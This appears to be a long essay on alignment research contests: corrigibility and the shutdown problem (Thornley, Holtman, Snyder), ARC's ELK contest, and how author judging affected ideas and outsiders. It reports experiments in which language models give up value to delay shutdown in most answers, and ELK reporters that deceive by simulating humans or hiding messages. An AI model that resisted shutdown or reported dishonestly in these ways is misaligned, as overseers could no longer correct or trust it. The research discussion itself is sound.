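Someone could therefore exploit such an agent. It might swap mint choc chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can plan never to accept plain mint after giving up mint choc chip, and stick to that plan. Some philosophers call this irrational, but he argues that engineers only need it to be possible.

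POST, together with other conditions, implies what Thornley calls Neutrality. A neutral agent never accepts worse results merely to change the chances of early or late shutdown. Suppose an agent is writing a legal brief that will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, with a 65% chance of early shutdown. It could spend time on a script that cuts this chance to 25%, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. The expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score writes the script. A neutral agent doesn't, because the brief would score lower whether shutdown came early or late.

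Neutral agents could still resist shutdown by accident, or deliberately when doing so takes very little effort, for example by building a robot that will interfere later if things go well. Thornley expects the methods that take the least effort to be easy to notice, since hiding them would take more. Developers could then shut down and retrain the agent.

### Snyder's choice between two conditions

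Soares expected Snyder's result to be useful for analysing other proposals, and it does help with this one. Snyder considers two conditions that both sound reasonable. The first applies when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, and requires the agent to choose the one with the higher expected value. The second applies when one action is better if shutdown happens and also better if it doesn't, and requires the agent to choose that action. He proved that no agent can always satisfy both without circular preferences. An example with invented numbers shows why:

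| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition implies that the agent prefers A to B and C to D. The second implies that it prefers B to C and D to A. Together, these preferences form a cycle.

Neutrality is very close to the second condition, so a neutral agent has to violate the first in some cases. It will sometimes choose an action with a lower expected value even when the alternative carries the same chance of shutdown. This makes the agent less competent, and competence is the third requirement.

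### From gridworlds to language models

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested the training method on simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a length of life. The agents learned the best strategy, which is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as they can in that time.

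Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 1 when the agent chooses evenly between two lengths and 0 when it always chooses the same one. In unfamiliar grids, agents with ordinary training scored 0, and those trained with the new method scored about 0.75. The agents trained with the new method also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had chosen, about 74% against 64–67%. Cullen and colleagues think random choice may have kept these agents from overfitting to the training grids.

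They also fine-tuned four language models on questions about when to shut down, then tested them on choices like the one about the legal brief. In October 2026, they announced that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their earlier language-model results, and that they had rerun the experiments. In the new results from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the share of answers in which a model gave something up to delay shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with the method than with ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 87% to 68%.

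When giving something up to delay shutdown gained the model only a little, the share of answers in which it did so fell by 17 to 27 points. The models also still took the action in about 95% or more of cases where it improved their work and they gave nothing up, so the training hadn't just made every choice more random. But on the main test, all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of answers or more, and the worst did in 93%. The training moves models towards Neutrality but leaves them a long way from it. These results also come from multiple-choice questions about imagined tasks.

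Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life or nine in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages five coins, while an ordinary agent collects nine. Both get the maximum usefulness score in these experiments, because the measure only compares lives of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Thornley replies that once people are using the agent, it usually won't get to choose how long its life is. If developers keep the chance of early shutdown small, the agent should work almost as though it expects a long life.

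Thorstad also questions the theorem's assumption that the agent cares only about what follows an attempt to interfere with the button, not about the attempt itself. An agent that respects human preferences might care a great deal about having ignored a request. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be harmful, so the agent might change its mind about what is best. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to interfering with the button, which is why he wants a safeguard that works even if the agent's goals are bad.

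### Did the proposal need Soares's approval?

Thornley has kept developing the proposal with a growing group of collaborators. His theorems appeared in *Philosophical Studies* and the first experiments in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so both had to satisfy people other than the contest judges. Researchers outside the group have also taken up parts of his work. Thorstad calls his statement of the problem a leading formulation but disputes what the theorem shows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the problem in nearly the same three parts and also argues for incomplete preferences.

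Soares also praised Snyder's entry, but *Towards Shutdownable Agents* doesn't mention it in its review of earlier work. The review does cite Koen Holtman, who didn't win a prize. An author's approval was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be included in this later work.

The contest may still have helped. It gave Thornley money and a public endorsement, and Soares and Wentworth are among the 35 people he thanks in the 2025 paper. It's unclear whether he would have got as far without this support. But Soares never said that the proposal worked, so later researchers had to judge that for themselves.

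### Holtman's claim

Holtman commented under the contest announcement that the technical problem of corrigibility was "mostly solved by now, even for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He thought the main open problem was the policy problem of forcing people who deploy AI to use the known methods even when it hurts their profits. When readers asked for evidence, he posted an annotated list of papers, including several of his own.

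Many of the papers use indifference methods, which Stuart Armstrong, one of the 2015 authors, had introduced. These methods add a correction to the agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth as much as carrying on. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the correction adds 10 to shutting down. Then *a* equals *b* in the earlier formula, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a button press.

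However, indifference can make the agent careless. Suppose the wire to the button is wearing out and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1. The agent expects a utility of 10 whether or not the button works, so it won't make the repair. Soares and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested an indifference method. The agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and the abstract of *Corrigibility* describes the problem as "wide-open".

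Holtman thinks they failed because they used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. If people usually press the button when something has gone wrong, then learning that they haven't pressed it is evidence that other things are going well. A conditional calculation includes that evidence, while a counterfactual one excludes it by keeping the rest of the world the same and supposing only that the button stays unpressed. His own *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* takes five of its six requirements from the 2015 paper and proves that a particular agent meets all six under stated boundary conditions.

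If the proof is right, it solves a version of the problem that the 2015 paper left open. One reader agreed that this would be a big deal, but called it a solution to a toy problem. A proof about an agent with a given utility function doesn't explain how to train a neural network to have that function. Holtman replied that his later papers spell out the connection to machine learning more clearly. He also said that until AGI exists, people can only speculate about how hard it will be to make it corrigible.

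Another reader wanted a solution for agents that search for ways to achieve goals beyond human ability. That would exclude the systems on Holtman's list that are safe because they aren't agents. Holtman answered that under the 2015 definition, making current systems corrigible takes little or no extra effort, as long as developers avoid certain reinforcement learning methods. The two agreed that powerful AI would need some kind of search, but they didn't settle whether Holtman's designs allowed enough of it.

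### Which shutdown problem?

The list covers several definitions of corrigibility. In one approach, an agent stops and asks a supervisor whenever it is unsure. Holtman says this approach rests on a somewhat different definition. In another, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent treats human instructions as evidence about what people want. Holtman points out that this agent becomes less corrigible as it learns more, so he doesn't count it as a full solution unless somebody fixes that.

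The written requirements also vary from one paper to another:

| Requirement | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down when asked | Yes | Yes | In specified circumstances |
| Don't prevent the request | Yes | Yes | In specified circumstances |
| Don't cause the request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pass the behaviour on to new systems | Yes | No | No |
| Otherwise pursue goals well | Yes | Yes | Yes |

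Thorstad drops the third requirement because he thinks an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe could reasonably encourage people to shut it down. Thornley leaves out the fourth, although his contest entry argued that people could train his agents to build only shutdownable successors. A later reply to a question about *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone does not guarantee this. A POST-agent will build another agent if doing so improves results for every length of life.

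Some recent tests cover even less of the problem. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded conversation and checks whether an agent stops, postpones, refuses or asks to verify who sent it. An agent could pass and still build a successor that ignores such requests. Nayebi (2026), however, still uses the five 2015 requirements to define corrigibility.

By the 2015 list, Holtman has a stronger claim than Thornley because he offers a proof that covers successors as well as the button. Nobody in the discussion found an error in the proof, but the reader who criticised Holtman's paper in most detail had read less than half of it. Thornley's proposal meets fewer of the requirements in theory, but it includes a training method that researchers have tried on real models. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* says that many of the other proposals are hard to implement with machine learning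 or to test on today's agents. It names only three with experimental support, and Holtman's isn't one of them.

Soares was well placed to say whether Holtman's proof solved the problem Soares had meant to pose. One reader wondered whether the 2015 authors agreed with Holtman's account of their failure, but none of them replied in the discussion. Holtman volunteered to join the panel and the organisers asked him to email them, but he isn't among the judges they named. He made his claim in a comment rather than a contest entry, so the judges never had to rule on it.

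## Did judging by the authors delay the use of good ideas?

Nobody ruled on Holtman's claim, but he had already published his proofs, so anyone who believed them could use them. An idea sent privately to a judge can be delayed more easily. The judge may not have time to read it, or may read it and never publish it. Other researchers may hear about it and not use it because the judge hasn't approved it.

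### Reading 197 proposals

If ARC had spent an hour on each of the 197 proposals, to take an illustrative figure, the reviews would have taken one person about five 40-hour weeks. That is 5% of a year's work for ARC's two researchers, assuming each worked 50 weeks. Proposals that needed a new counterexample must have taken longer. At three hours for every proposal, the total would be nearly 15 weeks. By the time ARC extended the contest, Mark Xu was doing all the reviews.

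ARC would otherwise have spent those weeks on its own ELK work, but entrants don't seem to have waited long. One reader commented under the results that ARC's "blazing speed" impressed them more than anything else in the post, and another congratulated ARC on reviewing so many proposals so quickly. ARC saved time by replying to whole families of proposals at once, so few entrants learned exactly what was wrong with their own.

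The contest also had a cut-off. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it didn't plan to spend time evaluating proposals that arrived after 15 February 2022, though people could still email a promising one and ARC "might consider it for a prize". ARC published its counterexamples to most of the entries only after that date, so someone who read them and thought of a repair had no assurance that anyone would look at it. The cut-off may have held up more ideas than ARC's reading of the entries did, because entrants had just received the best explanation so far of why their proposals failed. ARC's Paul Christiano did still discuss one proposal at length in the comments.

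### Unfamiliar ideas in a crowd

A judge with many entries may also treat unusual ones worse. Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant search, narrow attention*, studied how 922 organisations handled 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. They measured three kinds of distance between each suggestion and what the organisation already knew: content, structural and personal. Each kind independently made the organisation less likely to pay attention to a suggestion, and all three effects were stronger when more suggestions came in.

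In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka explains the result by comparing it to returning from a week's holiday to a full inbox, when many people deal with the easy requests first. Staff in many organisations also feel pressure to act on a fixed share of suggestions, which pushes them towards ideas that are easy to carry out. He recommends aiming for 100 ideas from very different people rather than 10,000 from anyone.

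The organisations in the study received 114 suggestions each on average, so 197 proposals was a lot for two researchers. But ARC had no quota to fill, and it offered its largest prize for ideas it hadn't considered before. Both should have weakened the effect, but P.'s fifth proposal shows that they didn't remove it entirely. ARC grouped that proposal with a familiar approach and applied the same counterexample, although P. wanted to train quite a different kind of model.

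The families in ARC's final results cover about 90% of the entries, leaving roughly 20 that the results don't describe. If the contest attracted an idea unfamiliar to ARC, it could well be among those 20. Those entries could also be the ones that made the least sense.

ScienMag's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024) describes a follow-up in which Dahlander, Piezunka and Sanghyun Park analysed 1.44 million ideas for improving organisations' websites. The organisations announced which ideas they had chosen. Organisations that chose more consistently tended to favour similar ideas, and contributors gradually adjusted their proposals to fit.

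ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Entrants couldn't have copied the first-round winners, because ARC announced only the winners' names and prize amounts. They may have followed the ELK report, which describes ARC's own strategies in detail, or the four earlier proposals that won retroactive prizes. They may also have converged because ELK has a limited number of natural approaches. Telling these explanations apart would require proposals from people who had seen the problem but not ARC's attempts to solve it.

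### Entries that stayed private

The Alignment Research Center asked entrants to keep their proposals private until 15 February, which could delay publication by about six weeks for somebody who entered at the start of January. It then encouraged entrants to post their own proposals rather than publishing them all itself. At least five described or linked to theirs under the results, including one who had won $10,000. Others may have posted theirs elsewhere.

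ARC's summaries were enough for many purposes. For example, some entrants wanted the predictor to hand part of its work to a second AI that reasons in human terms. The predictor would run for a while, and the reporter would translate its internal state into a description the second AI could understand. The second AI would continue the reasoning, and the reporter would translate the result back. This wouldn't save a human simulator any computation, because it has to do the human-style reasoning itself before it can produce a description. An honest reporter might save the predictor some computation, so training might favour honesty.

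ARC's counterexample was a reporter that invents a scene. It describes a computer in the corner of the room running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and makes that computer's output crucial to what happens next. The second AI then has to do the calculation to predict the scene. The predictor can use the result, but the description has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

Anyone could take up this idea, or look for a way around the counterexample, without seeing the entries. But a summary leaves out the details that distinguish one entry from others in its family, and in P.'s case the verdict depended on those details. One reader asked whether there was a separate post about making the reporter useful to another AI, the approach that won the most prizes. The $10,000 winner had linked to such a proposal in the same thread and apologised for being "a bit late", so the entrant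 caused that delay, not ARC.

### Did anyone wait for ARC's approval?

An entrant whose proposal passed messages through a chain of reporters came closest to doing so. After failing to win, they asked ARC where they had gone wrong, or why the proposal was "simply not useful, apparently". ARC had warned in the post above that missing a prize wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value, but this entrant took it as one. They still posted the proposal, so they hadn't quite given up on it.

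Another reader didn't wait before building on a suggestion from some entrants, which was to train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. The reader proposed translating the internal state of each predictor *M*ₙ into that of the slightly weaker *M*ₙ₋₁, and translating only the weakest, *M*₁, into human terms. A dishonest translator would then have to simulate *M*ₙ₋₁, which should save much less computation than simulating a person because *M*ₙ₋₁ is only a little simpler than *M*ₙ.

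The same reader then looked for a counterexample. Extra complexity might do little for the translator over several steps and then suddenly make simulation the easier option. The reader thought P.'s method might help with that. An outsider had combined ideas from two other entries and acted as both builder and breaker, although ARC had approved neither idea as a solution.

Sometimes a verdict could save people time. One entrant proposed training many reporters, testing them on random inputs and looking for honest ones among the outliers. The entrant reasoned that the honest reporters should form the smaller group because training produces them less often than human simulators. The reply, apparently from ARC, was that there are exponentially many ways to alter a human simulator so that it behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs. Training is more likely to produce any one of these than an honest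 reporter, so there would be a huge number of small groups and no way to tell which was honest. On reflection, the entrant decided that the approach was "an interesting dead end".

### What became of the winning ideas

Sam Marks's continuity penalty won the largest prize of the first round, but it had a problem of definition, because two similar internal states of the predictor can describe very different worlds.

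ARC considered making the predictor learn a representation without that problem, but wasn't sure one exists. It also gave an example in which gradual changes in a ball's momentum lead to abrupt changes in its position a few seconds later. ARC said it hadn't seen or found a definition of continuity that avoided these difficulties. A worst-case solution would have needed such a definition no matter who judged it. A rough measure might have been enough for a practical experiment, and nobody needed ARC's permission to try one.

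Within the year, ARC had turned to mechanistic anomaly detection rather than Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's approach of making the reporter useful to another AI. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't much resemble any of the winning approaches.

At least two of the winners went on to do related work. Jacob Hilton later joined ARC as a researcher, and Marks co-wrote the study by Cywiński and colleagues on models that keep secrets, though it doesn't use his continuity penalty. The contest seems to have been better at bringing people into the field than at getting their proposals used, which fits its purpose of finding potential hires.

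The nearest thing to a dated example of delay is the idea of labelling training data with the quality of the evaluator. ARC objected to it in 2022, and Harris and colleagues tested it in 2026. But nothing suggests that anyone had shelved the idea because of ARC's objection, and the method didn't work reliably. The experiment also needed a language model that could use a description of its evaluator, and the models of early 2022 were much weaker.

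Several contestants used consistency between answers to make hidden messages harder to send, and this idea was put to use sooner. Burns and colleagues published their method for finding consistent representations of truth in 2022, the year of the contest. They may not have got the idea from the contest. Even so, ARC's objections to consistent but dishonest reporters didn't stop a closely related idea from becoming influential within months. Thornley likewise kept developing his shutdown proposal, although Soares never said that it worked.

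### Was there much to adopt?

A simpler explanation for why so few ELK proposals led to progress is that few were both new and good. ARC said most of them explored approaches it had also considered. A LessWrong moderator who later highlighted one of ARC's follow-up posts wasn't aware of any proposal, or at least any new one, that people had found incredibly promising. If that is right, there were few good new ideas for author judging to delay.

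ARC's statement is weaker evidence than it looks. If ARC had wrongly rejected a good idea in 2021, it would have recognised the idea in 2022 and not counted it as new. The moderator's impression probably depended partly on what ARC had said in public.

But if ARC had buried a valuable idea, somebody should have revived it successfully by now. More than four years have passed, researchers have far better models to experiment on, and ARC described most of the approaches publicly. The revival that most resembles a contest entry, by Harris and colleagues, had mixed results. This makes the simpler explanation more likely, at least for the ideas that ARC described. It is much weaker evidence about the 20 or so entries that ARC didn't describe.

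### When AI systems write the solutions

Since 2022, AI systems have made solutions much easier to write, and mathematicians have already had trouble checking some of them. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten research problems that the contributors had solved but not published. They posted the problems, gave everyone a week, and left discussion of the answers to a message board. The FAS Current's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers found some answers nearly impossible to vet. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, complained in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* of mistakes that no human who understood the terms would make.

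For the next round, the organisers recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI systems produced 39 solutions. At least two referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it, and an editorial board then gave each a single verdict. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

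The solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones. One answer to a probability problem relied on two results that it credited to published work. Neither seems to appear in the works cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. Experts take a long time to find an error like this because the text around it looks careful.

First Proof's referees did their main work at a two-day meeting. If all 30 worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours on each solution. At that rate, judging the ELK entries would have taken one person more than a year. The comparison exaggerates ARC's burden, since two or three people had to check each proof in full, while ARC could stop as soon as it found a counterexample. On the other hand, First Proof's problems had known solutions, while nobody had a solution to ELK.

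The problem contributors had a limited role in the grading. They suggested referees and gave quick opinions on how intricate each solution was. Before the test, they had also written down what they considered new in their own proofs and how difficult they thought the problems were. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had asked for which values of *p* a certain inequality about weighted coin flips holds. They regarded a connection to an old conjecture as the main novelty of their solution. One AI system missed the connection but proved the inequality for *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6, a result that seems to be new. All three referees recommended accepting its answer with minor revisions, so an answer could succeed without the idea the contributors had in mind.

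Richard Schwartz, who wrote one of the problems, seems to have been among the referees. He had adapted the problem from his own theorem about the shortest paper strip that can form a Möbius band, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them didn't cite his paper. One of those two did cite older work on the subject, and a reviewer called it "pretty shocking" that the bibliography left out "mine". But the organisers had told referees never to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below minor revisions because of its citations, and the editors followed that rule. If Schwartz had been the only judge and had no such rule, those two solutions might have been rated lower.

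Writing solutions has since become even cheaper. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, or $3.60 per problem. The most successful system solved nine for $1,888. The organisers again needed 30 experts to grade the results, but this time they deducted points for wrong answers to give systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's system did leave some problems unanswered. ARC had no such penalty in 2022, when the effort of writing a proposal somewhat limited the number of entries. If cheap AI-written proposals had brought in ten times as many, one person spending an hour on each would have needed 49 weeks to read them.

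Formal verification can make the verdict on a proof much quicker without making its ideas easy to use. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's Claude model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, although it runs to about 17 million lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize but didn't pose the problem, hadn't decided in December whether to pay. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* repeats its president's remark to the BBC that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era".

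Mathematicians can rely on the theorem without waiting for the institute, but reusing the methods behind it will take longer. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge at first released only the Lean version and hadn't yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

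## Did judging by the authors put outsiders off?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the ELK contest largely to find people it might hire, so it could miss a potential hire when an outsider stayed away, even if that person's proposal would have failed. Some of these outsiders were newcomers who had done little or no alignment research. Others were established machine-learning researchers with few ties to the small community that works on alignment, and they are more likely than newcomers to doubt the judges rather than their own ability.

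### What it cost a newcomer to enter

Holden Karnofsky wrote *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* partly because ARC worried that good candidates were "selecting themselves out" by overestimating how much experience they needed. He also called the ELK report "extremely dense", said nobody had tested it for clarity, and expected most people to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

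*Open Thread 207*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, passed the invitation on to more readers and gave Mark Xu's idea of a good candidate. In a comment, someone from ARC allowed about ten hours for reading the report, ten for resolving confusions and ten for working on an idea. The commenter said that someone with a technical degree and no alignment background who produced a decent proposal in that time would be a "pretty good fit" for alignment research. Slower people might be a good fit too, the commenter added, so the 30 hours applies to a talented beginner and others should expect to take longer.

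Other people gave figures for themselves:

| Person | Experience | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Computer science degree, co-wrote the ELK report | About 20 hours (her estimate if she had started from the finished report) | A 50% chance of a $5,000 prize |
| Holden Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical training, but many conversations with Paul Christiano | 20–30 hours | Proposals that ARC valued at $15,000 |
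| Rohin Shah | Alignment researcher | About 6 hours | One strategy and a counterexample to it |

Cotra's estimate implies an expected payment of 0.5 × $5,000 / 20 = $125 an hour, without counting the larger prizes. The contest paid less than that. The Alignment Research Center awarded $274,000 across 197 proposals, an average of about $1,390 each, or $46 an hour for someone who spent 30 hours. That average includes proposals from experienced researchers, and 141 of the 197 proposals earned nothing.

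Some people explained publicly why they were hesitating. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies in two hours, but suspected that anything so easy must rest on a misunderstanding and didn't want to waste ARC's time by submitting them. Others urged the engineer to send them anyway, and someone from ARC confirmed that it wanted to see them. Another reader had felt able to contribute to alignment for the first time, until the published counterexamples introduced so many unfamiliar terms that asking questions began to seem overwhelming. This reader couldn't tell whether they were unsuited to the work or just needed to persist, and suggested a live walkthrough.

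The reader who disliked the uncertain end date had other commitments and wanted to spread the work over a few weeks. They worried that Karnofsky's post would attract enough entries for ARC to close the contest early. ARC extended it instead, but that didn't help anyone who had already decided not to enter.

These three people were worried about the difficulty of the material, their own ability and the schedule. None of them objected to ARC being the judge, and a contest with an automatic test could have raised the same worries. The engineer's reason comes closest to a drawback of author judging, since someone submitting to an automatic proof checker wouldn't worry about wasting a judge's time. Several public questions on ELK also went unanswered, which probably discouraged people who were already unsure of themselves.

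Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who considered entering but didn't. Karnofsky asked readers to report how long they had spent and how far they had got, but only a few answered in the comments, and someone who gave up on the report after two pages probably would not have replied.

### Who won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named seven paid winners from the 25 people who entered the first round. Besides Sam Marks and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, they were Scott Viteri ($10,000), the anonymous P. ($10,000), Maria Shakhova ($5,000), Jacob Hilton ($10,000), and Hilton and Holly Mandel for a joint entry ($5,000). ARC gave no information about their backgrounds, and no one seems to have counted how many of the contest's winners were new to alignment.

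The limited evidence points both ways. One of the four people who won retroactive prizes had been on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the discussion, for about a month. This winner hadn't expected an award and said it made them want to try harder at ELK. But someone new to the forum could still be an experienced researcher.

Viteri, on the other hand, had already helped somebody else win. Another retroactive prizewinner estimated that they would have been half as likely to have their idea without reading an earlier comment of his. The prizewinner calculated his share with the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Together the two were certain to produce the idea, while the prizewinner alone had a ½ chance and Viteri alone had none. Viteri therefore adds nothing if he comes first and ½ if he comes second, which averages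 to ¼. The prizewinner suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the money, and believed that it did.

Hilton and Marks both stayed in the field, but ARC's list doesn't include what they were doing before the contest, so we can't tell from it whether the contest brought them in.

Better evidence comes from an entrant who later reviewed the contest's influence. ELK was one of their first exposures to AI safety, and they entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley. They describe weekend retreats on ELK and people discussing training strategies over lunch and dinner. They also persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend stayed and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

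The same review mentions frequent complaints that the report was long and dense. People also didn't understand how ELK fitted into a wider plan for alignment, or whether solving it would leave other problems. The reviewer found ARC's reasons for its worst-case standard unconvincing but still thought the contest had taught them a great deal. These newcomers had the advantage of being able to ask the person sitting next to them.

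### Outsiders in industrial contests

Companies post scientific problems on the website InnoCentive, mostly ones that their own laboratories have tried and failed to solve. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems from 26 firms. Of the 14,659 people who opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution, and the firms paid 59 people for solving 49 of the problems.

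Fewer than 7% of the people who read a full problem submitted anything. So if several hundred people read about ELK without entering, that alone wouldn't show that ARC's judging had put them off.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). In a statistical model that accounted for people choosing which problems to attempt, each extra point raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%, so someone at 7 would have had about 21% better odds than someone at 1.

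This estimate is rather fragile. The *p*-value for distance was 0.05 in the main analysis and rose to 0.11 when the researchers left out people who worked in teams. People also rated their own distance from the problem, and the firms may have favoured solutions that looked different from what their own scientists had tried.

The study also gives some support to ARC's worry about people ruling themselves out. Women made up 15.6% of those who opened a problem but only 11.4% of those who submitted a solution. About 8.0% of the women who submitted won, compared with 5.7% of the men. Only nine women won, so chance could account for that gap, although the researchers' model found a larger and statistically significant advantage for women.

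InnoCentive used a form of author judging in which the firms that supplied the problems also chose the winners, and people from distant fields still won. But InnoCentive's staff helped each firm write a statement with criteria for a solution, and the firm judged the submissions without knowing who had sent them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) knew who had sent each ELK entry, and it warned in its announcement that the "rules of the game" weren't fully precise. If ELK did put off more outsiders than an InnoCentive problem would have, vague criteria are a likelier cause than judging by the authors.

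Most of the outsiders on InnoCentive were experts in something. About 65% of the survey's respondents had doctorates, and the winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for everyone else. These outsiders were more like established researchers trying a new field than beginners with 30 hours to spare.

### After a rejection

An outsider who loses may not try again, and how the judge rejects them could make a difference. In *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2019) examined what happened after an organisation didn't choose the first idea someone sent it. Their data cover more than 70,000 organisations and about 1.3 million contributors.

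INSEAD Knowledge's *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say “No Thanks”* reports that 88% of first-time contributors got no reply at all. They were less likely to send a second idea than people who received a plain rejection, and a rejection with an explanation encouraged more people to return than a plain one did. The most effective rejections matched the contributor's writing style, for example by answering a formal submission formally. It made no difference how closely the explanation engaged with the idea.

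Organisations choose whom to answer, so they may have replied more often to people who were likely to return anyway. With that caveat, the study's results are fairly favourable to ARC. At least one losing entrant mentioned that ARC had notified them, and ARC published counterexamples covering about 90% of the proposals. If the content of an explanation matters as little as the study found, a paragraph about a family of proposals might encourage people almost as much as individual comments.

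ELK entrants probably cared more about the content, though. Someone suggesting a new product to a supermarket hasn't usually spent 30 hours on it, and doesn't need to know why the idea failed to suggest another. An ELK entrant does need to know, because the next proposal has to survive the same objection. Even entrants who wanted to return had little opportunity after the deadline.

An earlier contest did give people several chances. Christiano ran the AI Alignment Prize with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev from 2017. In announcing the first winners, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *From Announcement*, said that the entries had exceeded their hopes and that they had tripled the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. Entries then fell, according to the Alignment Forum's page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*:

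| Round | Entries | People awarded prizes | Winners per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 | 15 |
| Second | 37 | 5 | 14 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | 17 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | 40 |

By the last round, the number of entries had fallen by three-quarters, even though an entrant's chance of winning had more than doubled. The prize was for work on alignment in general, and its judges weren't assessing solutions to a problem they had written, so a discretionary prize can lose entrants without author judging.

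The Alignment Forum page names two bottlenecks, the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to organise. One participant suggested another reason: some first-round entrants had lost heart because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could produce. The participant had felt this way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motivation. Another commenter thought that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had the financial support to do so. A third-round entrant replied that they had developed their entry in their spare time, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules.

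### How the judges looked to established researchers

AI Alignment Awards, which ran the contests on the shutdown problem and goal misgeneralisation, said its "main target audience" was people new to alignment research. But the sharpest criticism of its judges was about the impression they would make on established machine-learning researchers.

A commenter, Jan, skimmed the publication records of the four judges, Nate Soares, John Wentworth, Richard Ngo and Lauro Langosco. Together they seemed to have one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, Langosco's on goal misgeneralisation. Langosco was early in his PhD and had ten citations, but Jan thought outside researchers would recognise his credentials most easily. Jan expected the panel to judge well, but worried that an outsider might conclude that a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars to give away couldn't find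 one senior machine-learning researcher to take its ideas seriously.

Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He expected the large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He thought the judging would probably be fair, but that the damage to the field's reputation could still cancel out much of the benefit. In his view, the Inverse Scaling Prize reduced the problem by using a more precise rubric, a larger and more diverse panel, and extra reviewers.

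The organisers replied that the judges were among the few people who had studied the two problems. They considered the judges' credentials reasonable, though well short of those of a professor with thousands of citations. Ngo worked at OpenAI, Langosco was studying at Cambridge, and Soares had more than 500 citations. Several machine-learning people had given the organisers feedback before the launch, and none had called the panel extremely weird. The organisers also pointed out that they hadn't designed the contests to attract established researchers.

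Jan wasn't convinced. Jan guessed that more than 60% of the people in their lab would react badly if they looked up the judges and answered honestly, though nobody seems to have asked them. They might decide that concern about alignment came mostly from people who knew nothing about machine learning, or that the community looked down on peer review. Jan was willing to reconsider after hearing whom the organisers had consulted.

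Both sides could be right, because when only a handful of people have studied a problem, its authors will be among the best-informed judges, but the panel will also look closed to outsiders. Jan thought this was relatively easy to fix and offered to suggest people who understood alignment and had stronger machine-learning credentials. One of them could have joined Soares and Langosco without replacing either.

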